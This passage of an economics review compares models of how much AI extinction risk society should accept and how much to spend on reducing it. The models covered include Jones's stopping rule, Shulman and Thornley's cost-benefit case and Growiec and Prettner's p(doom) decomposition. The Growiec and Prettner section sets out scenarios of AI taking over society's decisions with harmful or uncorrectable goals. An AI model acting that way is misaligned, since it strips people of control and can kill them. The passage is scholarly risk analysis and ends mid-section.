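Giving more weight to the future lowers the cut-offs if AI brings only wealth, but can raise them if AI also reduces deaths. When Jones reduces the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the cut-off for infinite growth falls from 7.1 per cent to 3.1 per cent with gamma at 2. If AI also halves deaths, the cut-off rises from 30 per cent to 91 per cent. The birth rate stays the same in this calculation, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever, and at a very low discount rate those extra people dominate the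 total.

Jones argues that the result does not depend on this endless growth, and gives an example without it. A fixed number of people are born each year and their lifespans double, so the population doubles once. With no discounting, a utilitarian would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction in return. That is still an enormous risk, but it is well below 91 per cent because population growth does not compound.

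The later version of the model separates the rate at which people discount their own lives from the rate at which society discounts future generations. In Jones's slides, its cut-offs are 2 per cent or less for a gamma of 2 or 3 if AI does not lengthen lives. If AI halves deaths, the cut-off is about 25 per cent for a gamma of 3, even if society does not discount future generations.

### Counting a larger population

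Longer lives raise welfare in Jones's model partly because more people are alive at any time. harsimony thinks it odd to consider only lifespans, since an AI that could double them could presumably affect the birth rate too, and the population could grow very quickly if digital minds count as people. harsimony therefore replaces births and deaths with a single population growth rate, and supposes that AI raises it from 1 per cent a year to 2 per cent. This raises the acceptable risk of extinction from 30 per cent in the original model to 52 per cent.

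Houlden makes a similar change to the simple model, where its effect is easier to see. If the population grows at rate n while AI runs, the stopping rule becomes

v(c) = g / (δ − n)

Each percentage point of population growth cancels a percentage point of extinction risk. If AI adds 1 per cent to the population each year and carries a 1 per cent yearly risk, society should never switch it off, even though extinction would be certain in the long run. Houlden points to a notorious version of this problem, in which a planner who maximises expected total welfare accepts an even chance of extinction if survival would slightly more than double total welfare, and accepts the same bet again each time humanity survives.

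harsimony tries to prevent this by making extra people count for less as the population grows, just as extra consumption does. Using the logarithm of population brings the acceptable risk down to 36 per cent. A more sharply curved function brings it down to 8 per cent.

The 36 per cent figure rests on a mistake. To simplify the algebra, harsimony sets today's population to 1, on the grounds that shifting a utility function changes nothing. But the logarithm of 1 is zero, which is also the value of extinction, so in this calculation everyone now alive is worth no more than extinction. If the formula uses 8 billion people instead, faster population growth adds only a per cent or two to welfare.

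The 8 per cent figure is more informative. harsimony found that with today's population in the formula, the more curved function gives almost the same cut-off at any rate of population growth, because extra people hardly count and nearly all the remaining benefit is extra consumption. As expected, the result is close to Jones's 7.1 per cent for infinite growth without longer lives. A reader who rejects the idea that creating more people can make up for a risk of extinction would get roughly that cut-off.

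harsimony also compared the cut-offs with published guesses at the probability of an AI catastrophe, whose median was about 25 per cent. By that standard a planner would go ahead under every version except the most curved. But the cut-offs apply to a single decision. If society faced three such choices in a row and accepted a 30 per cent risk each time, its chance of surviving all three would be about one in three.

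### Growth without AI, and the value of a pause

In Jones's simple model, growth stops when the AI is switched off. Houlden instead lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year whenever AI is off, and spreads the risk over the years in which AI runs. Growth without AI weakens the case for running it, because AI now adds 8 percentage points of growth instead of 10, and because extinction destroys a future in which people would have become richer anyway.

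With 10 per cent growth under AI, a 1 per cent yearly risk and nearly logarithmic utility, allowing for 2 per cent growth without AI cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15 and the total chance of extinction from about 31 per cent to 14. With gamma at 2 or 3, society should not run the AI at all, even for the 4.5 years in Jones's table. (Jones's fuller model also includes 2 per cent growth without AI, but there a one-time risk brings permanently faster growth, and society should still accept a risk of up to 4.9 per cent.) If AI raises growth to 30 per cent, ordinary growth matters much less.

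Houlden then asks whether society should delay AI to make it safer. In the first test, AI would bring 30 per cent growth at a 1 per cent yearly risk, and a six-month pause would lower that risk to either 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause would also postpone the growth, which a planner who discounts the future counts as a loss. Houlden finds the pause worthwhile only when utility is close to logarithmic and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. At best, the pause raises the value of the future by 3.27 per cent.

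Pausing helps most when people are keenest on growth, because they would run the AI for longest and so gain most from a lower risk in each year of use. People with a higher gamma would use it only briefly.

Houlden next let the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. The original results included pauses of 5 years and 13 years, and the 13-year pause cut the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.27 per cent. In many cases, though, it was best not to pause. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code, which had found the best choice among nearby options instead of the best overall. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases where the published table has no pause, so the original post understates the case for waiting.

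Jones left safety work out of the 2023 paper but noted that it might be best to delay AI until the risk could fall no further. A 2025 paper by Jones examines how much to spend on reducing that risk. The value of a delay depends on how much safer AI becomes in the meantime, and Houlden's rates of safety improvement are assumptions. Houlden also warns that waiting is unlikely to help unless people invest in safety research during the pause.

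Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, treats the productivity of safety research as the central unknown. At Houlden's slower rate, the danger takes about seven years to halve. In Gan's main scenario, which draws on the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, it halves in 2.9 months if a laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety. Gan notes that nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes.

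## Models in which the risk depends on growth, timing and control of AI

Jones's stopping rule assumes that the yearly risk from AI is constant. In three other models, the risk changes as AI takes control of the economy, as society gets richer, or as people learn more about the technology. These models have conflicting implications for how quickly to proceed with AI.

### Handing over control

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, break the chance of an AI catastrophe into four steps. Let p₁ be the probability that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within some period, and p₂ the probability that it then takes over society's main decisions. After a takeover, the AI's goals may conflict with human welfare from the start, with probability p₃. If they don't, the AI may still be impossible to correct when circumstances change, with probability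 p₄. The chance of extinction or permanent loss of human power is

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

If each step has a probability of one half, the total is 19 per cent. The total can be almost the same if the AI is certain to arrive but has only a 30 per cent chance of taking over. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has asked experts for the separate probabilities.

| Outcome | Yearly growth in the model | What happens to people |
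|---|---|---|
| No such AI, or AI under human control | 1.75% | They survive |
| Takeover by AI with good, correctable goals | 5–40%, most plausibly 20–30% | They survive and become immensely rich |
| Takeover by AI with bad goals | None that benefits people | Extinction at once |
| Takeover by AI with good goals that nobody can correct | As fast as in the good takeover, while people last | Extinction later |

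An AI could cause a catastrophe without being hostile. It might maximise human consumption but define consumption in a way that leaves out something vital, such as breathable air, or includes something lethal, such as a new addictive drug. An AI with sound goals might let the side effects of growth build up, or stop working after people had lost the ability to run the economy without it.

Growiec and Prettner's model allows very fast growth only after an AI takeover, on the grounds that human decisions would be too slow. They expect AI under human control to raise growth somewhat, but their calculations use the same 1.75 per cent growth rate for that case as for a world without such AI. Leaving out this increase makes handing control to AI look better than it should.

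With a discount rate of 3 per cent and growth of 30 per cent after a takeover, the most that society should accept is:

| Gamma | Highest acceptable chance of immediate extinction | Earliest acceptable date for certain extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Anything short of certainty | 20 years after takeover |
| 1 (log utility) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

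The authors prefer a gamma of 1.5 and conclude that society should avoid such AI unless it is almost completely safe. But the fall from 45 per cent to 0.28 per cent depends heavily on a less visible assumption, the level of consumption at which living is no better than being dead. The published results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that level. Under log utility, this makes a year of life worth about 11 years of consumption, which is roughly comparable to Jones's six. The value rises to about 430 years of consumption with gamma at 1.5, and to about 47,000 with gamma at 2.

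Resetting the value of a year of life to six years of consumption, as in Jones's model, raises the acceptable risk at a gamma of 1.5 from 0.28 per cent to 16 per cent. The earliest acceptable date for certain extinction moves from 196 years away to 63. At a gamma of 2, the acceptable risk becomes 8 per cent. Society should still refuse many of the gambles that AI researchers describe, but it no longer needs to require that AI be "almost completely safe".

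### Paying to remove the danger

Growiec and Prettner also suppose that nobody can stop AI, and ask what people would pay to make it safe. They compare a risky AI future with a safe one that is equally rich. The willingness to pay is the fraction of consumption that would have to be cut from the safe future every year, forever, to make people equally happy with either. They report it only for log utility, because with a higher gamma people would either refuse the AI or give up almost everything.

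For an immediate extinction risk of p, the share of consumption that people would keep works out as

e^(−p · (10.8 + g/ρ))

where g is growth under AI and ρ the discount rate. The 10.8 is the value of a year of life today, in years of consumption, and g/ρ adds the value of future growth. With a 10 per cent risk, 30 per cent growth and a 3 per cent discount rate, the exponent is −2.08 and people keep an eighth of their consumption. Across all the growth and discount rates in the paper, they would give up between 69 per cent and nearly 100 per cent to remove a 10 per cent risk. At 30 per cent growth the results are:

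| Danger removed | Discount rate 1% | 3% | 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of extinction at once | 98% | 87% | 81% |
| The same, plus a 10% chance of extinction after 50 years | 99.9% | 94% | 85% |
| 1% chance at once, plus 1% after 50 years | 52% | 25% | 18% |
| Certain extinction after 100 years | Almost 100% | 92% | 27% |

The assumed rapid growth explains these large sacrifices as much as the fear of death does. When consumption grows by 30 per cent a year, someone who gives up seven-eighths of it is back at today's standard of living in seven years.

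The discount rate matters far more when extinction comes later. At 3 per cent, a unit of utility a century from now counts for 5 per cent of one today, and at 5 per cent it counts for 0.7 per cent. Raising the rate from 3 to 5 per cent therefore cuts the payment from 92 to 27 per cent of consumption.

A constant danger of extinction from other causes has the same effect as a higher discount rate, since people may not live to enjoy the future they are paying for. For example, a 2 per cent yearly risk of extinction through nuclear war would by itself reduce the payment from 92 to 27 per cent. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) uses this effect to argue that, in general, a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to invest in preventing it.

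Growiec and Prettner call current underinvestment in AI safety "colossal" and cite an estimate that the world spent about $50 million in 2020 on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. But their figures are for the value of eliminating the risk entirely. Parson's objection to Posner's asteroid calculation also applies, because their model does not connect spending with the amount of risk it removes.

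### Getting rich enough to be careful

In one of Growiec and Prettner's scenarios, the yearly risk rises with consumption and the AI does not reduce it. At their preferred settings, society should never accept such an AI. They adapted this scenario from Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), but in the original model people respond to the danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that faster technological progress can make humanity more likely to survive, even if every new technology adds to the danger.

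Part of the argument does not depend on economics. Suppose the yearly risk depends only on how advanced technology is. Total risk then depends on how dangerous each level of technology is and how many years society spends at it. Faster progress shortens the time spent at every level, so it lowers total risk if technology eventually makes the world safe. If technology never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed. Halting progress also makes catastrophe certain, because even a small yearly risk eventually leads to one if it never falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine sending the world back to 1924. The yearly risk might drop, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again.

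Wealth supplies a reason to expect safety later. In the model, society consumes a share x of what its technology can produce and gives up the rest for safety, through measures such as bans on risky processes or monitoring for pandemics. The yearly risk is

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

where A is the level of technology and δ̄ a constant. Alpha measures how strongly technology adds to the danger, and beta how strongly sacrifice reduces it. A poor society sets x at 1, because it badly needs the consumption and has a less valuable future to protect. As in Jones's model, survival becomes more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer, so they give up a growing share. Risk first rises and then falls, a pattern the authors call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after similar curves that economists draw for pollution.

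Their example starts in 1949, when two superpowers could first fight a nuclear war, and uses a gamma of 1.5 with growth and discount rates of 2 per cent. In it, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent now and peaks around 2049, and humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology leapt ten years ahead, people would skip a decade with a total risk of 1.1 per cent, and the chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. Several of these numbers are illustrative, so the direction of the change is more informative than its size.

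### When faster growth does not help

The argument depends on gamma being above 1. If gamma is 1 or below, people continue to value extra consumption so highly that the risk falls too slowly, if at all, and catastrophe is eventually certain. If it is below 1, faster growth can even bring catastrophe sooner. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models an extreme case in which people value each extra unit of AI services equally, no matter how much they already have, so growth no longer makes safety more valuable relative to consumption.

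Safety measures must also be able to outpace the danger (in the formula, beta must exceed alpha). Otherwise society can survive only by cutting its consumption towards zero. Aschenbrenner warned in the original 2020 paper that catastrophe might be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and safety research soon runs into diminishing returns. That version tied the danger to consumption. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that new technology is the more likely source of the worst risks, according to *Summary*, an online digest of one of his papers. In the later version, technology can raise the risk directly.

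In practice, acceleration is rarely even. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case in which protective measures improve independently of dangerous technology, dividing the danger by (1 + t)² after t years. If dangerous technology grows as the square root of (1 + t), humanity has a 14 per cent chance of surviving forever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the chance is zero. Faster AI with no matching improvement in safety looks more like this case than like the even acceleration in the main model.

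Speed also loses much of its advantage if the danger comes from developing a technology rather than from having it, as in Jones's models. When each experiment carries a fixed risk, running the experiments faster changes the date of a catastrophe but not its probability, and never running the most dangerous ones is safer still. If experiments are more dangerous when they happen at the same time, running them faster raises the total risk. Good policy can offset this increase in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, but mainly because the model assumes that one safety measure covers many experiments at once. Testing wastewater for new diseases fits that assumption, but equipment that each laboratory must buy for itself does not.

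The model assumes a single planner who becomes more cautious as incomes rise, but companies racing each other may not. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study competing developers and find that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk of doom.

In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) qualify their claim. They argue that some rate of technological growth minimises total risk, and that this rate is typically above zero and may be high. Faster growth brings both more consumption and more safety only below that rate.

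### Waiting to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a case for slow adoption that doesn't depend on extinction or risk aversion. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be disastrous, for example by spreading disinformation or causing mass unemployment, and sectors that have adopted it may then be unable to switch back. All harm counts as lost output, and the planner maximises the average result.

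Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely that one ever will. A sector should switch when

yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being stuck × loss if stuck

Take an invented case. The new technology produces 1.5 units a year in some sector and the old one produces 1, so the yearly gain is 0.5. There is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is the disastrous kind, in which case disaster strikes at a rate of 5 per cent a year. A sector that has switched has an even chance of being stuck, with damage equal to twice its output. The discount rate is 5 per cent and the old technology improves by 1 per cent a year. If the new one improves by 2.5 per cent a year, the expected loss is

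0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5 × [1/0.04 + 1.5/0.025] = 0.425

and the sector should switch at once. If it improves by 4 per cent a year, the last term becomes 1.5/0.01, the expected loss rises to 0.875, and the sector should wait about six years.

It can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly. Its harms grow along with its abilities, and a short delay loses little of the total value of its benefits because most of them lie far in the future. This holds only if damages are large and rise in proportion to the technology's productivity. Faster improvement can also speed up adoption in the early years by widening the new technology's lead over the old one.

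In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the best plan is to start in sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and spread to others as fears fade, usually slowly at first and then faster. Firms that bear only part of the damage will move too quickly. In the main version of the model, people learn about the danger by waiting, and wider use does not reveal it any sooner. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this assumption by noting that many misuses come to light without widespread adoption. If people could learn only through use, they would have to use AI in the early sectors to find out how dangerous it is.

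### Is it safe to wait?

The models reach different conclusions about speed mostly because they make different assumptions about a society that holds back. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the old technology is harmless, so delay reduces output somewhat but provides information. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, dangerous technologies already exist, so delay means more years of exposure to them, and society learns nothing just by waiting. In Growiec and Prettner's, society faces no AI risk until it hands over control, so the main choice is whether to do so at all. After a takeover in which risk rises with consumption, faster growth is harmful. In a simplified version of that scenario, quadrupling the growth rate halves humanity's expected lifespan.

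Gan uses Bostrom's distinction between "state" hazard, which builds up each month that a model of a given ability is in the world, and "step" hazard, which comes with each advance to a stronger model. Slowing AI down adds months of state hazard. It doesn't change step hazard unless people use the extra time for research that makes later models safer.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn about slowing technology as a whole. Pausing AI alone, while incomes and safety research continue to grow, is closer to the sacrifices their planner makes for safety. They say their model is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps largely by bringing strict regulation sooner.

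## Shulman and Thornley: standard government accounting without future generations

The growth models calculate how much danger an ideal planner would accept. A government usually has the narrower task of deciding whether a particular safety programme is worth its cost. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley assess such programmes with the rules that US agencies already apply to road safety and pollution. They conclude that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear wars, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations count for nothing.

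Shulman and Thornley address the argument partly to longtermists, who hold that improving the distant future is a key moral priority and often defend spending on it by pointing to the vast number of people who might live later. The argument appeared as a preprint in 2023, as a working paper (Shulman and Thornley, 2024), and then in the collection *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025).

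### The calculation

Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. Their risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020). Ord estimates a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2120 and a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe if it arrives, which gives a 10 per cent risk from AI.

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Risk over 100 years from AI, pandemics and nuclear war | 10%, 3% and 5% |
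| Combined risk: 1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) | 17% |
| The same risk, per decade | 1.85% |
| Cut in the decade's risk from the programme | 0.1 percentage points |
| Chance that a given American dies in a catastrophe | at least 5 in 9 |
| US population | 330 million |
| American lives saved on average | 181,500 |
| Value at $7 million per life | $1.27 trillion |
| Value after ten years' discounting at 7% | $646 billion |
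| Cost of the programme | $400 billion |
| Benefits divided by costs | 1.6 |

The programme costs about $1,200 per American and lowers each American's risk of dying this decade by about 1 in 1,800. At $7 million per life, that reduction is worth $3,850, or just under $2,000 after discounting.

Most of these inputs are deliberately cautious. The $7 million VSL is the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, whose central figure for 2021 was $11.8 million. The 7 per cent discount rate is the higher of the two the White House's regulatory office tells agencies to use. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit at the end. They leave out smaller disasters and all foreign lives. About 80 per cent of the years of life saved would go to Americans already alive in 2025, and that share alone is worth $517 billion.

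Shulman and Thornley's itemised costs come to $319.6 billion, which they round up to $400 billion. Ten years of the Biden administration's plans for pandemic defence account for $176 billion, and a network to test water for new pathogens for another $122 billion. Measures against nuclear war would cost up to $10 billion, as would work on AI safety and governance, including research on making powerful systems do what people intend. AI makes up more than half of the estimated risk but only 3 per cent of the cost, and most of the money would be spent on pandemics.

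The $646 billion in benefits depends on the 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk, not on the 17 per cent risk itself. Shulman and Thornley support that reduction with a thought experiment rather than a model. They imagine a huge number of worlds that differ in whatever we are uncertain about, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least 1 in 1,000 of them. They call this "a low bar", and it may well be, but the programme fails a cost-benefit test if the true figure is below about 1 in 1,600.

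When Shulman and Thornley posted *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?* on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, Ord objected that governments should judge each part of a programme separately. If the whole only just passes, some parts probably fail, and a government following the rules would fund a smaller package. Thornley replied that the margin was thin because the inputs were so cautious, and added a paragraph with less cautious ones. Assuming the programme cuts risk by 0.5 percentage points instead of 0.1, which they consider a better estimate, raises the benefit-cost ratio to about 8. Using the central VSL and a 3 per cent discount rate as well raises it above 20. This resolves Ord's complaint about the margin, but the 0.5 is as much a judgement as the 0.1 was.

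Shulman and Thornley also check their result without using a VSL. Health economists often value treatments by the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which is a year of life, scaled down if lived in poor health. At $100,000 per QALY, the cautious version of the programme is worth $412 billion, barely more than it costs. At the older American benchmark of $50,000, it would be worth half that and fail a cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley reply that the $50,000 figure hasn't been updated for inflation or growth since the mid-1990s, and that many of the individual measures would still pass.

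### If the risks are ten times smaller

Suppose Ord's estimates are all ten times too high. The risk for the decade is then a little under 0.2 per cent, and a cut of 0.1 points would mean eliminating more than half of it, which is hard to believe of one country's programme. It is more natural to assume that the programme removes the same share of the danger as before, so that its benefits also fall tenfold:

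| Assumptions | Ratio with Ord's risks | Ratio with risks ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1-point cut, $7 million VSL, 7% discount rate | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| 0.5-point cut, $7 million VSL, 7% discount rate | 8 | 0.8 |
| 0.5-point cut, $11.8 million VSL, 3% discount rate | 20 | 2 |

The programme passes the cost-benefit test only under the most favourable of the three sets of assumptions. Shulman and Thornley say that their risk estimates need not be accurate, because it often suffices that the risks exceed some low value. This is a fair defence of the cheap items, since $10 billion spent on AI safety needs to achieve only a fortieth of what the full $400 billion must achieve. It does not justify the whole programme on cautious figures.

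Shulman and Thornley have a better reply to doubts about the risk estimates for pandemics, because it does not depend on forecasts of anything unprecedented. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion. Cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would therefore be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the pandemic measures would cost. Pandemics on this scale have struck about once a century, so the measures would need to prevent one in five. This reply covers most of the budget, but it can't be used for the part that deals with AI, which has no comparable record.

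(Two details of the AI estimate also matter. Ord's 10 per cent includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control, which need not involve 5 billion deaths. If AI did kill everyone, on the other hand, each American's chance of dying would be 1 instead of 5 in 9, and the benefit of preventing it would be 80 per cent higher. The even spread across decades could also be wrong in either direction, depending on when the most dangerous period comes.)

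### Can a VSL cover everyone dying together?

Economists estimate the VSL from changes in risk of around 1 in 10,000. *The Benefits and Costs of Social Distancing in Rich and Poor Countries* (2020), which used the VSL to value lockdowns, warns that it may not apply to much larger changes. In Bangladesh, for example, social distancing reduced the average person's modelled risk of death by 1 in 1,000.

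The changes in risk in Shulman and Thornley's calculation are of similar size, 1 in 1,800 in the cautious version and 1 in 360 with the larger cut. In the expected-utility model behind the table in this report's first section, multiplying the VSL by a risk of 1 in 360 overstates what a person would pay to remove that risk by less than 1 per cent. The total risk may be large, but the programme removes only a little of it, so the size of the change is not a serious problem. It would be a serious problem for a policy that removed a 10 or 50 per cent risk.

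Whether everyone dies together affects the VSL separately from how many people die. A roofer who accepts a risky job for better pay expects that, if he dies, family and friends will live on and inherit his savings. The VSL formula includes this benefit in v(w), the utility of dying. Extinction leaves nobody to inherit, so v(w) falls, the gap between the utility of living and dying widens, and the VSL rises. *The Paradox of Doom* supports this reasoning. In its model, a purely selfish person treats extinction like any other cause of death, because both shorten life in the same way. Someone who cares about descendants treats extinction as worse, because it removes the partial protection that having children offers against one's own death.

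Wage studies therefore probably understate what most parents would pay to prevent extinction, unless other features of the risk, such as its unfamiliarity, reduce that amount. Kent's argument from aversion to risk also supports a higher value. The EPA and the British Treasury have both recommended a higher VSL for cancer than for accidents because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley argue for a higher value on the same grounds, since they think nuclear winter and engineered plagues would also be worse ways to die. This argument is weaker for AI, since nobody knows how people would die in an AI catastrophe.

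### Why they leave out future generations

Shulman and Thornley think counting future people would be a problem because it would make the benefits much larger. If an enormous number of people could live later, their lives would probably be good, and a world with more good lives is better, then extinction is so great a loss that even a tiny reduction in its probability is worth almost any sacrifice today.

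Shulman and Thornley illustrate the mistake with Matheny's case for asteroid defence. Matheny counted future lives but judged the price by the standards of ordinary health programmes. A government willing to pay $100,000 for each of the 8 billion life-years in his estimate would spend up to $800 trillion, several times what the world produces in a year, to halve a 1-in-a-million risk.

A government that followed this reasoning everywhere could pay researchers in risky fields large salaries to do something else, or build underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation and never leave. It would raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to fund these projects. Shulman and Thornley call the policy "democratically unacceptable" because voters would not keep such a government in office. They also see something wrong with imposing it on people who do not want it.

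Ord thought this attacked a position nobody holds. He argued that believing future people matter equally does not commit anyone to unlimited sacrifice, just as believing foreigners matter equally does not. He also argued that elected leaders may act on ideals voters have not yet adopted, as they did in ending slavery. Thornley accepted that more moderate longtermist arguments exist, but replied that officials cannot use them to work out how much risk a measure must remove per billion dollars to deserve funding. The advantage of ordinary cost-benefit analysis here is that it sets a limit on spending as well as giving a reason to spend, although the limit is only as reliable as the guess about how effective the measure would be.

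Shulman and Thornley also argue that stopping at this limit gives up little safety. The best measures for protecting the distant future, including AI safety research, mostly pass the ordinary cost-benefit test, and each further measure removes less risk because measures partly duplicate one another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10 per cent chance that an escape ends in an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 per cent. Halving either chance cuts the total risk by half a percentage point, but then halving the other cuts it by only another quarter of a point.

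### Altruistic willingness to pay

Cost-benefit analysis can still count future generations indirectly, by including what people alive now would pay to protect them. This is part of their altruistic willingness to pay, which is what they would give up to uphold their moral commitments, whether to wilderness, foreigners or people not yet born. The law professors Eric Posner and Cass Sunstein argue that agencies should include it, and there are precedents. For example, the US Justice Department considered what people who do not use wheelchairs would pay to make buildings accessible to those who do.

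Shulman and Thornley would use this money for projects that do little for the present generation, especially refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. If Americans were willing to give an average of $5 each a year, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on such projects. They think longtermists may try to persuade people to give more, but should commit to not pushing governments beyond what citizens are willing to pay. Otherwise the public may shut longtermists out, fearing that they would use the state to impose burdens on everyone else.

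One objection is that people who care about strangers also care about the taxes those strangers pay, so the altruistic benefits and costs cancel out. Shulman and Thornley reply that future generations will not pay for the refuges. The amount of altruism is harder to estimate. They cite a survey in which 23 per cent of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. That share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers asked respondents to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77 per cent when they told respondents to assume a much better future. These results show that opinions can change, but they do not measure how much people would pay for refuges, and the $5 is only an illustration.

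### Andrew Leigh on unknown probabilities

Andrew Leigh, a minister in the Australian government, also thinks that present lives are enough to justify heavy spending, and cites a similar finding by Jones. In the lecture of May 2026 that the Australian Treasury published, he starts from the usual formula for social welfare, with one term added:

W = E ∫ e^(−ρt) · u(c_t) · S_t dt

Here S_t is 1 while humanity survives and 0 afterwards. A recession or a war lowers consumption, c_t, for a time, but extinction sets S_t to zero permanently, so everything that would have followed is lost.

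Leigh does give weight to future lives, and so objects to discounting them at ordinary rates. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, Christopher Columbus's life would be worth more than the lives of all 8 billion people alive today. Shulman and Thornley avoid this problem because they discount over only ten years.

Leigh separates two problems with probabilities. The first is that an official estimate may be wrong, which is more likely for extinction than for house fires, where long records show a yearly risk of about 1 in 300. The second is Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can specify the probabilities at all. Leigh accepts that this makes expected values harder to use, but thinks that abandoning cost-benefit analysis would remove a disciplined way of judging the size of the loss. For AI, he reports a survey of 2,778 researchers, whose median estimate of the probability of extinction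 or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question's wording. He does not settle on a figure of his own.

Instead he argues that uncertainty is a reason to spend more on prevention. There may be dangers that nobody has imagined yet, just as nobody a century ago worried about nuclear weapons, and after extinction nobody can learn from the mistake. Thornley was more neutral in the forum discussion, saying that a speculative but unbiased estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. Unimagined dangers are a reason to suspect that the total risk is higher than the listed risks suggest, but they give less reason to raise the estimate for AI in particular, which people have imagined in detail and may have exaggerated.

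Leigh also explains why governments might neglect spending that passes their own tests. Every country benefits when one makes the world safer, so each has reason to wait for the others, and a minister who prevents a disaster has no visible result to point to. He suggests that a country of Australia's size specialise in a narrower field, such as cyber security or the testing of AI systems. He does not propose a budget, and his argument from uncertainty does not imply a limit on spending.

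## Jones's spending model: how much of national income should go to reducing the risk?

Shulman and Thornley priced one programme of fixed size and guessed how much danger it would remove. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates how large such a programme should be. Jones had earlier used a growth model to study whether society should run a dangerous AI at all. The later paper assumes that AI is coming anyway and calculates the share of national income that people would give up to make it safer if they cared only about their own lives. At Jones's central settings, the answer is 15.8 per cent a year for ten years, which for the United States is close to $5 trillion a year. That figure depends on a units error in the model, and correcting it reduces the optimal spending to zero with the same inputs. Spending could still be justified if the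 risk were higher or under different assumptions about what money can achieve.

### Two rough sums

Jones begins by comparing AI risk to Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their economic activity during the pandemic, in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI over the next decade or two is at least that large. (This is the period given in Jones's published chapter in *The Economics of Transformative AI*; the March 2025 draft gives it as the next decade.) If the Covid response was reasonable, a similar sacrifice to reduce AI risk might be too.

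Jones puts little weight on this comparison and concedes that nobody thinks 4 per cent was the ideal amount. In an earlier paper, Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow assumed a mortality rate of 0.44 per cent and found that society would have paid 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic's deaths. The comparison also sets what people gave up against the deaths that happened anyway, rather than the deaths their sacrifice prevented.

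The second calculation uses a VSL of $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head of about $85,000. People could afford this because the $10 million covers all their remaining years, perhaps 40, while GDP per head is one year's income. If the danger will come once in the next 10 to 20 years, they could spread the payment over that period and give up 5 to 10 per cent of their income each year.

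But $100,000 is the price of removing the whole risk for certain. To work out how much to spend on removing only part of it, Jones needs to know how much each dollar reduces the risk.

### The spending rule

In the model, society has an income of y for one period, which might last ten years. It spends x on safety and consumes the rest, c. At the end of the period everyone dies with probability δ(x), which falls as x rises. Survivors go on to enjoy lives worth V, and a factor β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Welfare is

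u(y − x) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V

An extra dollar for safety costs people the utility they would have got from consuming it, u′(c). In return it lowers the risk by −δ′(x), and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. Society should keep spending until the two sides are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V

Let s be the share of income that goes to safety. Multiplying both sides by x and rearranging gives

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

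Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. The average American consumed about $56,000 in 2023, so a life valued at $10 million is worth roughly 180 years of consumption.

For a first estimate Jones chooses what are meant to be low numbers. The risk is 1 per cent, and 1 per cent more spending lowers it by a hundredth of 1 per cent of itself, an elasticity of 0.01. Then

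0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

and society should spend at least 1.8 per cent of GDP.

### The full model and its results

The rule is only a rough guide, because effectiveness and the remaining risk both change as spending rises. For an exact answer Jones specifies a curve. Part of the risk cannot be removed at any price, and each year's worth of GDP spent on safety removes a fixed fraction of whatever removable risk is left. These are the inputs:

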